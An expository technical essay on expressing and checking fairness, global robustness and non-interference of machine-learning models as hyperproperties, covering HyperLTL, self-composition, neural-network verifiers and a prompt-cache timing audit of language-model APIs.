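# Fairness, Non-Interference and Robustness of Learned Systems as Hyperproperties, and Whether Team-Semantic Temporal Logics Can Check Them

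## Runs, sets of runs and the limits of single-run specifications

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set of all runs of a system, rather than on each run separately. "The program never divides by zero" is an ordinary requirement on individual runs, because a single run that divides by zero is enough to show a violation. "The program's public output reveals nothing about the password" is a hyperproperty, because no single run shows whether a different password would have led to a different output. The word dates from 2008, and *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave the concept its standard theory. Most of the early examples came from computer security. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) also lists robustness and planning among the areas where hyperproperties appear.

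Many requirements for machine-learning systems concern more than one run. A bank wants its model to treat two similar applicants alike. A chatbot operator wants one customer's data not to affect another customer's answers. A regulator may want similar approval rates for two groups, which is a condition on a whole population. Temporal logic is the usual language for requirements that a computer can check automatically, but its standard form describes single runs. Researchers have extended it to sets of runs. HyperLTL adds quantifiers over runs, and TeamLTL uses team semantics, which evaluates a formula on a whole set of runs at once. Little published work connects TeamLTL to machine learning, so we have to work out largely from the definitions whether it can state and check requirements like the bank's.

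### A lending model and its traces

Suppose a toy model decides on loans. At step 0 it receives an applicant described by two atomic statements, which are each true or false at a given step. Statement g is true if the applicant belongs to a certain group, and h is true if the applicant's income is high. At step 1 the model answers, and a is true if it approves the loan and false otherwise. The claims about this model below follow from the definitions, not from any published study.

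A *trace* is the record of one run: an infinite sequence of steps, each listing the atomic statements true at that step. Loan decisions end, of course. Clarkson and Schneider's convention for a run that ends is to repeat its last step forever, so a high earner from the group who gets the loan has the trace {g,h}{a}{a}{a}… With four kinds of applicant and two answers, there are eight possible traces (∅ marks a step at which no atomic statement is true):

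| Applicant | Approval | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| In the group, high income | {g,h}{a}{a}… | {g,h}∅∅… |
| In the group, low income | {g}{a}{a}… | {g}∅∅… |
| Outside the group, high income | {h}{a}{a}… | {h}∅∅… |
| Outside the group, low income | ∅{a}{a}… | ∅∅∅… |

For checking, a system is a non-empty set of traces. These eight traces form 255 such sets, of which 81 give every kind of applicant at least one answer and 16 give every kind exactly one. The two of these 16 that matter most here are the *income model*, which approves exactly the high earners, and the *biased model*, which approves exactly the high earners outside the group. They differ only on high earners in the group, whose trace is {g,h}{a}{a}… in the income model and {g,h}∅∅… in the biased model.

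Realistic systems have far too many traces to list, often infinitely many, so a checker works from a *Kripke structure*: a finite graph of labelled states whose paths generate the traces. The biased model needs six states. Four of them are the kinds of applicant, one is "approved" with the label {a}, and one is "refused" with the label ∅. An arrow leads from each applicant state to the answer, and each answer state has an arrow back to itself. (The definition in Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, allows only one initial state. To comply, put a blank state in front of the four applicant states and shift every formula by one step. It is simpler to allow four initial states, and nothing below depends on the choice.)

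Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes one trace. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives its grammar in one line, where p is any atomic statement:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

A formula is true or false at a step i of a trace. The atom p is true at i if step i lists p, and "not" and "and" have their usual meaning. X φ ("next") is true at i if φ is true at i + 1. φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some step k ≥ i and φ is true at every step j with i ≤ j < k. F φ ("eventually") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

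*Model checking* is the problem of deciding whether a given Kripke structure satisfies a given formula. A structure satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its traces does. Both lending models satisfy ¬h → X ¬a, "no loan without a high income", but only the income model satisfies h → X a, "every high earner gets the loan". On the biased model, a checker would find the counterexample {g,h}∅∅…, and this one trace is enough to show that the model violates the formula.

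### The one-trace test

Clarkson and Schneider define a *trace property* as a set P of infinite traces. A system with trace set T satisfies it when T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it when T ∈ H, so H is in effect the set of permitted systems. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, which Clarkson and Schneider call its *lift*. A requirement H therefore expresses a trace property exactly when H is the lift of some P.

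A requirement H is a trace property exactly when, for every set of traces T, T meets H if and only if {t} meets H for each trace t in T. Suppose H is the lift of P. Then T meets H exactly when each trace in T lies in P, which is the same as each {t} meeting H. Conversely, suppose H satisfies the condition, and let P be the set of traces t for which {t} meets H. Then T meets H exactly when T ⊆ P, so H is the lift of P. *Synchronous Team Semantics for Temporal Logics* (Krebs, Meier and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition flatness for formulas evaluated on sets of traces.

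The test shows that "income alone decides approval" is a hyperproperty and not a trace property. Here the requirement means that any two traces that agree on h at step 0 also agree on a at step 1. All eight one-trace sets pass, because a trace always agrees with itself. If the requirement were a trace property, every system would therefore pass too. But the biased model contains {h}{a}{a}… and {g,h}∅∅…, which have the same income and different answers, so it fails. This means that no LTL formula, checked trace by trace, can express the requirement.

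The plain LTL formula h ↔ X a catches the biased model, but it is a stronger requirement than the original because it fixes the rule. Four rules base the decision on income alone (lend to everybody, to nobody, to high earners, to low earners), and the original requirement permits all four. One could write out these four and check them in turn, but with twenty income bands there are 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. A bank that could write down the right rule would also have had little reason to train a model. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) starts from this difficulty. It is hard to specify what it means for an image classifier to label images correctly, and much easier to specify how its labels for two related images should relate.

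The test also separates two unrelated uses of the word "fairness". In temporal logic, fairness concerns scheduling. A run is fair if, say, every process gets its turn infinitely often, which for one process is the LTL formula G F turn. Engineers mostly use fairness as an assumption, to discard unrealistic runs before checking something else. In a model of two traffic lights, for example, they would discard a run in which one light never changes again. Each run is fair or unfair regardless of the other runs, so scheduling fairness is a trace property. Fairness between people, the sense that matters for the bank, compares one applicant's treatment with another's. When a tool is advertised as supporting "fairness constraints", the term almost certainly refers to scheduling.

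### k-safety and self-composition

Some hyperproperties are much easier to check than others, and the easiest have violations that a few short observations can prove. For single traces the corresponding idea is a *safety property*: every violation has a "bad thing" in it, a finite beginning of the trace that no continuation can repair. Clarkson and Schneider carry this over to sets. A hyperproperty H is *k-safety* if, for every T that violates it, there is a set M of at most k finite traces such that

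- each member of M is the beginning of some trace in T, and
- every set of traces that contains a continuation of each member of M also violates H.

"Income alone decides approval" is a 2-safety hyperproperty. For the biased model, M consists of the two-step prefixes {h}{a} and {g,h}∅, in which income is the same but the answers differ. Extending these runs or adding others cannot remove the violation.

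Christakis and colleagues illustrate the difference between one run and two with their own bank example. The requirement that a person with no income should not get a loan is a 1-safety property. The requirement that an applicant whom the bank refuses should still be refused after a fall in income is a 2-safety property. The biased model meets this second requirement, because it refuses everyone in the group at either income and refuses only the low earners outside it. A model can therefore respond sensibly to changes in income and still fail the requirement that income alone decides.

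The number k can be larger. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a secret split into k shares, where the system must never output all k shares across its runs. Showing a violation may take k runs. If the requirement covers every k at once, no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation, although each violation still has a finite proof.

Other hyperproperties have no finite proof of violation. One is the requirement that *possible* answers do not depend on the group, so that whenever an applicant can get some answer, an applicant with the same income in the other group can get it too. A system with all eight traces meets this requirement, but removing four of them can leave the biased model, which does not. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty still satisfies it after traces are removed. This covers every k-safety hyperproperty,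 so the requirement is not k-safety for any k. A limit on mean response time over all runs also has no finite proof of violation, because however slow the runs so far, enough fast ones would bring the mean down. A condition on approval rates over a population raises a similar difficulty.

What makes k-safety useful is a construction called *self-composition*: run k copies of the system side by side and treat the combination as one system. A condition on k runs of the original then becomes a condition on single runs of the combined system. In the lending example, give the atoms of the two copies the subscripts 1 and 2. A trace of the doubled system lists at each step what is true in both copies, and the requirement becomes an ordinary LTL formula:

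(h₁ ↔ h₂) → X (a₁ ↔ a₂)

The two offending traces of the biased model combine into the single trace {h₁,g₂,h₂}{a₁}{a₁}…, which violates the formula. Any LTL model checker can find this trace. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that for every k-safety hyperproperty there is a safety property that the k-fold product of a system satisfies exactly when the system satisfies the hyperproperty.

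A version for programs needs no parallel execution. As *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) explains, one copies a program C, renames every variable in the copy, and runs C and then the copy. If the public variables of the two match at the start, they must match at the end. The construction carries over to neural networks. *CertiFair* (2022) joins two copies of a network into a product network to check fairness over pairs of inputs with standard techniques.

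Combining k copies of a structure with n states produces nᵏ combined states. For the lending model, two copies give 36 pairs, of which a run can reach 20, so the growth is negligible. For a system with a million states, two copies give 10¹² pairs, though a practical tool need not visit them all.

### HyperLTL

Doubling the system by hand is clumsy, and the formula above no longer refers to the system anyone actually built. HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced, puts the comparison in the formula. It adds trace variables π, π′ and so on, which quantifiers bind at the front:

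ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ

φ ::= p_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here ∀π means "for every trace π in the set" and ∃π "for some trace π in the set". The atom p_π is true if p is true at the current step of the trace that π stands for. The temporal operators move all the chosen traces forward together, so X φ looks at the next step of each of them. "Income alone decides approval" becomes:

∀π. ∀π′. (h_π ↔ h_π′) → X (a_π ↔ a_π′)

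In the biased model, π and π′ each range over the four traces, so the formula must hold for 16 pairs. The pair {h}{a}{a}… and {g,h}∅∅… makes the left side of the arrow true and the right side false, so the model fails. The formula closely resembles observational determinism, a security requirement that runs with the same public input show the same public output.

Older logics such as CTL* also have quantifiers over paths, but Clarkson and colleagues show that these keep only one path in scope at a time. In "for all paths, for all paths, φ", the inner quantifier replaces the outer path with a new one, so φ cannot refer back to the outer path to compare the two.

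With an existential quantifier HyperLTL can also express the requirement about possible answers, which two-fold self-composition cannot handle:

∀π. ∃π′. (h_π ↔ h_π′) ∧ (g_π ↔ ¬g_π′) ∧ X (a_π ↔ a_π′)

The system with all eight traces satisfies this formula but not the previous one. The two formulas give the same result for any model that always gives the same answer to the same kind of applicant. They can differ for a system that samples its output, because such a system routinely gives the same applicant different answers on different occasions.

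### What counts as a run

None of this applies to a learned system until someone decides what one run of it is.

For a classifier, the natural trace is a single input with its output, which is how Christakis and colleagues treat it. The lending model's traces have the same form. Time hardly matters in such a trace, and the interesting properties mostly compare traces.

When a language model samples its text, a single prompt has many runs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats the model as a function from a string to a probability distribution over tokens (words or pieces of words). This makes generation a Markov chain, a graph whose arrows carry probabilities. Each state is the text so far, and each arrow adds a token, except that a finished text loops back to itself forever. A run is one path through this graph.

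A language model may have too many possible runs for the set of them to be informative. The usual final layer gives every token a probability above zero, so unless something excludes the unlikely tokens, every prompt can lead to every continuation. The set of possible outputs is then the same for all prompts, and requirements about possible answers hold trivially, while "same prompt, same output" always fails. Gross and colleagues exclude unlikely tokens to limit the size of the model. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until their joint probability reaches a threshold, and never more than a fixed number. With at most three tokens per step, ten steps give at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete texts. The choice of cutoff can affect which requirements such a model meets.

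A set of runs also leaves out how likely each run is. If one prompt leads to a refusal 1% of the time and another 90% of the time, the set records only that refusal is possible for both. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018), in *HyperPCTL*, designed a logic that compares probabilities between independent executions, which PCTL, the logic that Gross and colleagues use, cannot do. Another option is to treat the random seed as part of the input, so that each run has a fixed outcome. Christakis and colleagues do something like this for a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their 20-safety property compares ten games from an original starting position with ten from an easier one, using the same ten seeds for both, and requires the program to win at least as often from the easier start.

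In a service with many users, one run can be the service's entire history. Clarkson and colleagues encode such a system, following an older model of security, so that each step after the first records which user issued which command and what every user can then observe. Checking whether one user affects another then means comparing two histories, one with the first user's commands and one without them. But an engineer who monitors the service might reasonably treat each session as a separate run, and this choice can change whether a requirement concerns one trace or several. Suppose the bank's service handles applicants one after another, and each step of its history records an applicant and the answer. "No two high earners in the same history get different answers" is then a condition on one trace, which LTL can express as ¬(F (h ∧ a) ∧ F (h ∧ ¬a)). With one applicant per run, the same comparison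 needs two traces. The single-trace version is weaker, though, because it never compares applicants from different histories.

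## Robustness and equal treatment of similar people as conditions on pairs of runs

A classifier is robust if small changes to its input do not change its answer. The change may be noise in a sensor reading, a few altered pixels, or a few euros more on an applicant's payslip. This requirement has a local version, which is a trace property, and a global version, which is a hyperproperty.

### One reference input, or every pair

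*Local robustness* concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input x₀. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define it for a neural network f and a tolerance ε:

∀x′. ‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x₀)) = class(f(x′))

The double bars stand for the distance between two inputs, and class(f(x)) is the label with the highest score. The formula mentions two inputs, but x₀ is a constant. We can therefore run the network once on x₀, record the label c, and test each run against "if the input lies within ε of x₀, the output is c". Each run passes or fails this test regardless of the other runs, so the requirement is a trace property if c is fixed beforehand. If c is left open and x₀ and its neighbours only have to get the same label, a violation takes two runs.

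*Global robustness* applies to every pair of nearby inputs:

∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Every one-trace system passes, because an input has the same label as itself. Two nearby inputs with different labels fail together, so by the one-trace test this is not a trace property. It is 2-safety, because the two runs, up to the step that shows the label, prove the violation. (Athavale and colleagues use longer traces than an input with its label. They record the values at every layer of the network, so that each layer is a step in time. Temporal formulas contain only true-or-false statements, so stating nearness in one takes extra work.)

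### Why the plain definition permits only constant classifiers

Suppose a bank's model approves only applicants with an income of at least €30,000, and the tolerance ε is €100. Applicants with incomes of €29,950 and €30,010 are within the tolerance but get different answers, so the model is not globally robust. Moving the cutoff does not fix this, because two incomes within €100 of each other can always fall on opposite sides of it.

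Let x and y be any two inputs in a connected input space, meaning one that is not split into separate pieces. Then there is a chain of inputs x = p₀, p₁, …, pₙ = y in which each is within ε of the next. For example, 200 steps of €100 are enough to get from €20,000 to €40,000. A globally robust classifier gives each input in the chain the same label as the next, so x and y have the same label. Since x and y were arbitrary, every input has the same label.

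The chain breaks if the input space has gaps wider than ε. Categorical features such as employment status create such gaps, and two fairness verification methods, *CertiFair* and Biswas and Rajan's Fairify, divide the input space along them. But the argument still applies within each part. Athavale and colleagues object that, under such a division, changing only the continuous inputs can never change the label, although a robust classifier normally has to allow such changes.

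### Leaving room for a boundary

One repair is to limit how much the network's numerical output can change, instead of comparing labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires inputs within ε of each other to have outputs within δ of each other. The output can then change by up to δ at each step along the chain, and so by up to 200δ over 200 steps. This condition suits a controller that sets a speed or an angle, but however small δ is, two nearby applicants can still get different labels.

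Another repair adds an output that means "not robust here". *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) attributes this version to Leino and colleagues. A pair of nearby inputs passes if both have the same label or at least one has the extra label. The bank's model would meet this condition if it gave the extra label to all incomes between €29,900 and €30,100, because no step of €100 can cross that band. The bank could send those applicants to a human. But a model that gives everybody the extra label also passes.

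Athavale and colleagues instead use the network's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier is usually a softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these numbers is the *confidence*. For a threshold κ, their condition is:

∀x, x′. ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

The bank's model may now change its answer at €30,000, provided that its confidence is at most κ for incomes within €100 of that point. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this condition too strict for some networks and proposed a symmetric version, which requires equal labels only if both inputs have a confidence above κ. Confident refusals and confident approvals then need only be more than €100 apart, whereas the original condition requires a gap of about €200.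 The symmetric version makes sense if somebody reviews the low-confidence cases, but it exempts pairs that matter if the bank acts on every answer.

A network whose confidence never exceeds κ satisfies both versions trivially, so a proof of either means little without an input on which the network's confidence exceeds κ.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

*Individual fairness* is the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. *CertiFair* takes the idea from Dwork and colleagues' work of 2012 and gives each feature i its own tolerance δᵢ:

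∀x, x′. (|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for every i) → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Equal treatment of similar people has the same form as global robustness, with a different notion of nearness. Deciding which people count as similar is the difficult part, and no verifier can help with that.

*Dependency fairness* is a special case in which only a protected attribute, such as gender, may differ. If s stands for the protected attribute and n for everything else, the condition is class(f(s, n)) = class(f(s′, n)) for all s, s′ and n. In the lending model, "Income alone decides approval" is this condition with group membership as the protected attribute. The terms vary; *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), for example, uses "individual fairness" for this special case. The constant-classifier argument does not apply here because n is held fixed, so no chain connects one income to another.

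The argument above does apply once numerical features get a tolerance above zero. *CertiFair* also checks this looser notion of similarity, and reports that one network, trained on the Adult data set to predict incomes from US census records, passes for every combination of categorical features. By that argument, the network's answer cannot depend on age or working hours once the categorical features are fixed. Its accuracy was still 82.34%, compared with 84.55% for a network with ordinary training, but probably no one would say fairness requires ignoring working hours.

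Dependency fairness, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. Boetius and Leue point out that a developer can meet it by withholding the protected attribute from the network. Other features, such as an address, may still reveal the attribute, so discrimination can continue even when the condition holds.

### CertiFair's product network

*CertiFair* applies self-composition to neural networks. The procedure has three steps:

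1. Put two copies of the network side by side. In each layer, the new weight matrix contains the old one twice along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the copies do not influence each other.
2. Feed in a pair (x, x′) and add a final node that computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, where h is the 0-or-1 decision. The node outputs 1 if the decisions differ. It needs only ReLU units, which compute max(0, a), because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0).
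3. Use a verifier for single networks to search for a pair of similar inputs with an output above 0.

The verifier either finds two similar people whom the network treats differently or proves that no such pair exists, in which case the network is fair on the whole input domain. PeregriNN, the verifier in *CertiFair*, first replaces each ReLU with a few linear constraints that are slightly looser than the ReLU itself. It then refines this approximation until it has either a real counterexample or a proof. This verification problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all networks.

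The experiments used Adult and three other data sets: German (credit risk), Compas (reoffending) and Law School (bar exam results). The networks had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, or 30 for German. *CertiFair* divided the input space by categorical features and counted the parts without a counterexample. It also trained networks with an added penalty on unequal treatment. For pairs that differ only in the protected attribute, the results were:

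| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Parts proved fair, ordinary training | Parts proved fair, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| Compas | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

Ordinary training produced networks that fail in most parts of the input space, and removing much of the problem lowered accuracy by two or three points. However, the percentages count combinations of features rather than people, so a combination that describes nobody has the same weight as one that describes thousands. *CertiFair* gives no running times.

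The fairness certificate comes from the verifier after training, because the training penalty alone does not guarantee fairness. The penalty is an upper bound on the difference in output over all pairs, similar or not, so it can reach zero only if the network's output is constant.

*CertiFair* also compared global checks with local checks, which cover only the areas around the training examples. On Adult, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.03, the local check certified 100% and the global check 65.98%. With a tolerance of 0.02, the local check certified 89.25% and the global check 6.56%. Local checks can therefore miss most of the unfairness in a network, at least for people unlike those in the training data.

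### Boetius and Leue's auxiliary networks

A product network still needs a verifier that accepts conditions linking the two inputs. Verifiers commonly take a simpler specification, made up of a lower and upper limit for each input variable (a box) and a condition on the output. Boetius and Leue move any part of the requirement that doesn't fit this form into two small auxiliary networks. They construct these networks by hand instead of training them, so the networks express the requirement exactly.

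For global robustness with a limit δ on the change in output, the input network receives an input x and a shift τ, each coordinate of which lies between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x + τ, moving the second point back into the permitted domain if necessary. Each point goes through its own copy of the network under test. The output network then computes δ minus the largest difference between the two results, which is negative exactly when the pair violates the requirement. The verifier only has to show that this number is never negative for any x and τ in a box.

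More complicated conditions work in the same way. Replacing "and" with a minimum and "or" with a maximum turns the rule for the "not robust here" label into a single number that is non-negative when the rule holds. ReLU units can compute both operations, since max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b. For dependency fairness, the input network takes one person's record and produces a version of it for each value of the protected attribute. Five ethnic groups would require five copies of the network under test. Comparing these records two at a time would require only two copies, but more checks.

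Boetius and Leue also encode monotonicity (a higher input never raises a given output) and Lipschitz continuity (the output changes by at most K times the change in input). They report no experiments, but they name α,β-CROWN as a promising verifier for the task because it already accepts networks with arbitrary connections.

### Confidence thresholds in Marabou

Athavale and colleagues' 2024 method also starts from two copies of the network. It uses Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case distinctions for ReLU units, to search for a counterexample. A counterexample is a pair of close enough inputs that the network labels differently, one of them with confidence above κ. Marabou has no operation for expressing that two labels differ, so the method runs separate queries for each label.

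The main obstacle is softmax, because it contains exponentials and Marabou accepts only piecewise-linear functions. The method replaces a label's softmax value with a sigmoid of the gap between that label's score and the best other score, then replaces the sigmoid with 35 linear segments. The first replacement is exact for two labels, but for n labels it can shift the confidence by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is about 0.17 for three labels and 0.33 for five. The proofs remain sound if the check uses a correspondingly lower threshold, but some counterexamples may be false alarms.

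The experiments used the same four data sets as *CertiFair*, with networks of up to 50 neurons. On German Credit, the method found counterexamples to robustness for thresholds below 0.7. The lowest threshold it could prove was 0.75, which took 45 seconds to find. For Adult, Law School and COMPAS, Athavale and colleagues report proofs for confidence values above 0.5, each within 50 seconds.

These last results may be less reassuring than they look. With two labels, as in Adult and Law School, the confidence is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of exactly 0.5 exempts only ties. The constant-classifier argument then applies again, and a proof at that threshold would mean that continuous inputs in effect never change the label.

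The German Credit network treats people alike regardless of gender (proved in 10 seconds) and age (11 seconds) at a confidence threshold of 0.5. On COMPAS, Marabou found unequal treatment by gender within 8 seconds at 0.5. For ethnicity, it found counterexamples at 0.5 and, in 26 seconds, at 0.99. It proved fairness at 0.999, which took 2 hours and 51 minutes. Running the network on a counterexample gave a true confidence of 0.969, so whether the network is fair at thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999 remains open. A court using this network would have a guarantee of equal treatment by ethnicity only for defendants whose results have a confidence above 99.9%.

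### Larger networks since 2024

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues replaced this method with a tool called TwoSafe. A checker that approximates each copy separately loses the information that the two inputs are close, so its errors add up. TwoSafe tracks both runs and the difference between them. In a small example with two identical inputs, subtracting the separate estimates at one neuron gives a possible difference anywhere from −1 to 1, while tracking the difference directly gives the correct value, 0.

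The method needs a way to describe all close pairs at once. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05p

y = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05q

where s, p and q each range from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs across the domain together, and the private terms let them differ by at most 0.1. This covers exactly the permitted pairs. Where the estimates are too coarse for a verdict, TwoSafe halves the range of one of these variables and tries again.

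For the original condition, in which only one input has to be confident, the lowest thresholds proved were:

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Lowest κ proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.45 s |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.70 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s |
| Human activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.40 s |
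| Human activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.50 s |

The 2024 method ran out of memory on the activity network. Size alone does not determine the difficulty, since the largest network took less than two seconds and the collision-avoidance network, ACAS Xu, took almost two hours. One likely reason is that the activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which Athavale and colleagues say has helped with other verification problems. They also found inputs that reach the required confidence for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs could hold only because no input reaches that confidence.

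On the activity network with ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, the check of the original condition timed out after two hours, while the check of the symmetric condition succeeded in 11 seconds. At κ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample even to the symmetric condition.

Fukuda and colleagues work with larger networks, of 305 to 9,518 neurons, and with the limit on output differences. Their tool, SABRE, also tracks the difference between the two runs at each neuron. If the result is inconclusive, SABRE analyzes positive and negative differences separately. With time limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours per problem, an existing tool settled 115 of 817 problems and SABRE settled another 204, for a combined 39%. For the image networks, "global" refers only to a small box around one seed image, in which each pixel may change by at most 12/256 of its range. SABRE compares all close pairs in that box, which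 is more than local robustness requires, but the box contains only a tiny fraction of possible images.

Verification of pair conditions is limited to much smaller networks than verification of single-run conditions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that ordinary verification becomes difficult beyond a few million neurons. For pairs drawn from a whole input domain, the largest network in these experiments has 500 neurons.

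Another option is to change the model. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a true-or-false formula has a solution, to check the global robustness and fairness of networks built from logic gates. Zhang and Sun instead build dependency fairness into training. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair. Such a network is easy to find, because one with all weights at zero gives everyone the same answer. They then restrict each training update so that it provably preserves fairness, using randomised response, a survey technique that hides individual answers behind random noise. They do this because checking fairness after training has a poor record. They cite Biswas and Rajan's test of 25 classifiers, in which the verifier showed 19 to be unfair, left 6 undecided and proved none fair.

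### Language models

For a language model, the natural version of dependency fairness compares a prompt with a copy that differs only in the protected attribute. *COFT* (2026) offers a guarantee of this general kind without retraining the model. At each step of the answer, the method compares the model's next-token scores under the original prompt and under a copy that masks the attribute. It reduces the differences between the scores and keeps only tokens that pass a statistical filter for both prompts.

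The guarantee is much weaker than a proof about all pairs. It limits how often the filter fails on average, and assumes that new prompts resemble the examples used to calibrate it. A single pair of prompts with unequal answers would refute dependency fairness without violating *COFT*'s guarantee. The guarantee also applies to each token separately. If the failure rate were 1% per token, adding up the rates for a 100-token answer would give a limit of 100%, which places no constraint on the answer as a whole.

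## Non-interference: whether one user's data can change another user's output

*Non-interference* requires that one user's data have no effect on what another user sees. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described it in 1982 for computers shared by people with different security clearances. Each input and output is either low (anyone may see it) or high (secret). The same low inputs must produce the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs are. To check whether Ben can learn about Ana through a service they share, we treat Ana's inputs as high and Ben's inputs and outputs as low.

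In HyperLTL, with l for low input and o for low output, the requirement is:

∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same chatbot. Let s be true if Ana has told it that she is ill, l if Ben asks how she is, and o if the chatbot tells him that she is ill. Two possible runs differ only in the secret:

{l,s}{o}{o}… and {l}∅∅…

Ben's input is the same in both runs at every step, but his output differs from step 1 on, so the chatbot violates the formula. Either run alone would satisfy it. If the chatbot told Ben nothing in either run, the two runs together would also satisfy it.

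When inputs keep arriving, this formula has no finite proof of violation. Two runs may already have different outputs, but if Ben's inputs differ later, the left side of the arrow becomes false and the pair passes after all. A step-by-step version avoids the problem:

∀π. ∀π′. (o_π ↔ o_π′) W ¬(l_π ↔ l_π′)

Here φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. The outputs must therefore agree until the inputs first differ. This version is a 2-safety property, so self-composition works. The two versions are equivalent if any two runs can always continue with the same low inputs. Both express *observational determinism*, which means that the system must look deterministic to Ben.

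### Systems with several possible answers

A chatbot that samples its answers fails both formulas even if it ignores Ana's data, because two runs with identical inputs can have different outputs. If the chatbot flips a coin to decide what to tell Ben, there are four runs: {l,s}{o}…, {l,s}∅…, {l}{o}… and {l}∅….

*Generalised non-interference* requires only that every output Ben can see is possible with every secret. In the notation used here, Beutner and Finkbeiner's formula for it is:

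∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ((l_π ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π″)) ∧ G (s_π′ ↔ s_π″)

The third run combines Ben's side of π with Ana's side of π′. The coin-flipping chatbot meets the requirement because it has all the combinations. Without the run {l,s}∅… it would fail, and Ben could conclude from the answer ∅ that Ana is well. Since removing a run can violate the requirement, the requirement is not k-safety for any k.

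Beutner and Finkbeiner also give a formula for a variant of *non-inference*, which requires every run to have a counterpart that looks the same to Ben and has no high input. The three remaining runs satisfy this, because {l}{o}… and {l}∅… have no high input and together give both answers. Non-inference therefore prevents Ben from being certain that Ana is ill, but not from being certain that she is well.

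Sets of traces leave out probabilities. Generalised non-interference therefore still holds if the chatbot says "ill" 90% of the time when Ana is ill and 10% of the time when she is well, even though Ben learns a lot about her health. *Probabilistic non-interference* is stronger. It requires the same low inputs to give the same distribution of low outputs for every secret, so a logic needs probabilities to express it.

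One can also treat the random seed as a low input and return to the original formula, but this is stricter than necessary. Suppose the chatbot tells Ben "ill" if a hidden coin shows heads and Ana is ill, or tails and she is well. Ben gets each answer half the time regardless of Ana's health, so he learns nothing about it. But with the coin fixed, his answer depends on her health, so the formula fails.

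In a learned service, Ana's data can affect Ben's output through training data, shared serving infrastructure, or a shared context or memory. The best measurements are of the serving infrastructure.

### Shared prompt caches

Before a language model answers, it computes intermediate values for every token of the prompt. Many providers keep these values in a *prompt cache* and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. Reuse saves time, so a fast response may reveal that somebody recently sent that text. Whether this is interference depends on what counts as an output, and response time must count if the user can measure it.

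In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters between 1 and 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a new ending, and measured the time to the first token of the answer. They also timed completely new prompts for comparison. Using 250 measurements of each kind and a significance threshold of 10⁻⁸, they tested whether both sets of times could come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is thus probabilistic non-interference for response times, which such a test can refute but not prove.

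The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and 7 of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven because it shared the cache for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors. It shared the cache for GPT-4o mini only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues notified them. The leak mainly lets an attacker confirm a guess about how someone's prompt begins. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts token by token, partly because each guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement.

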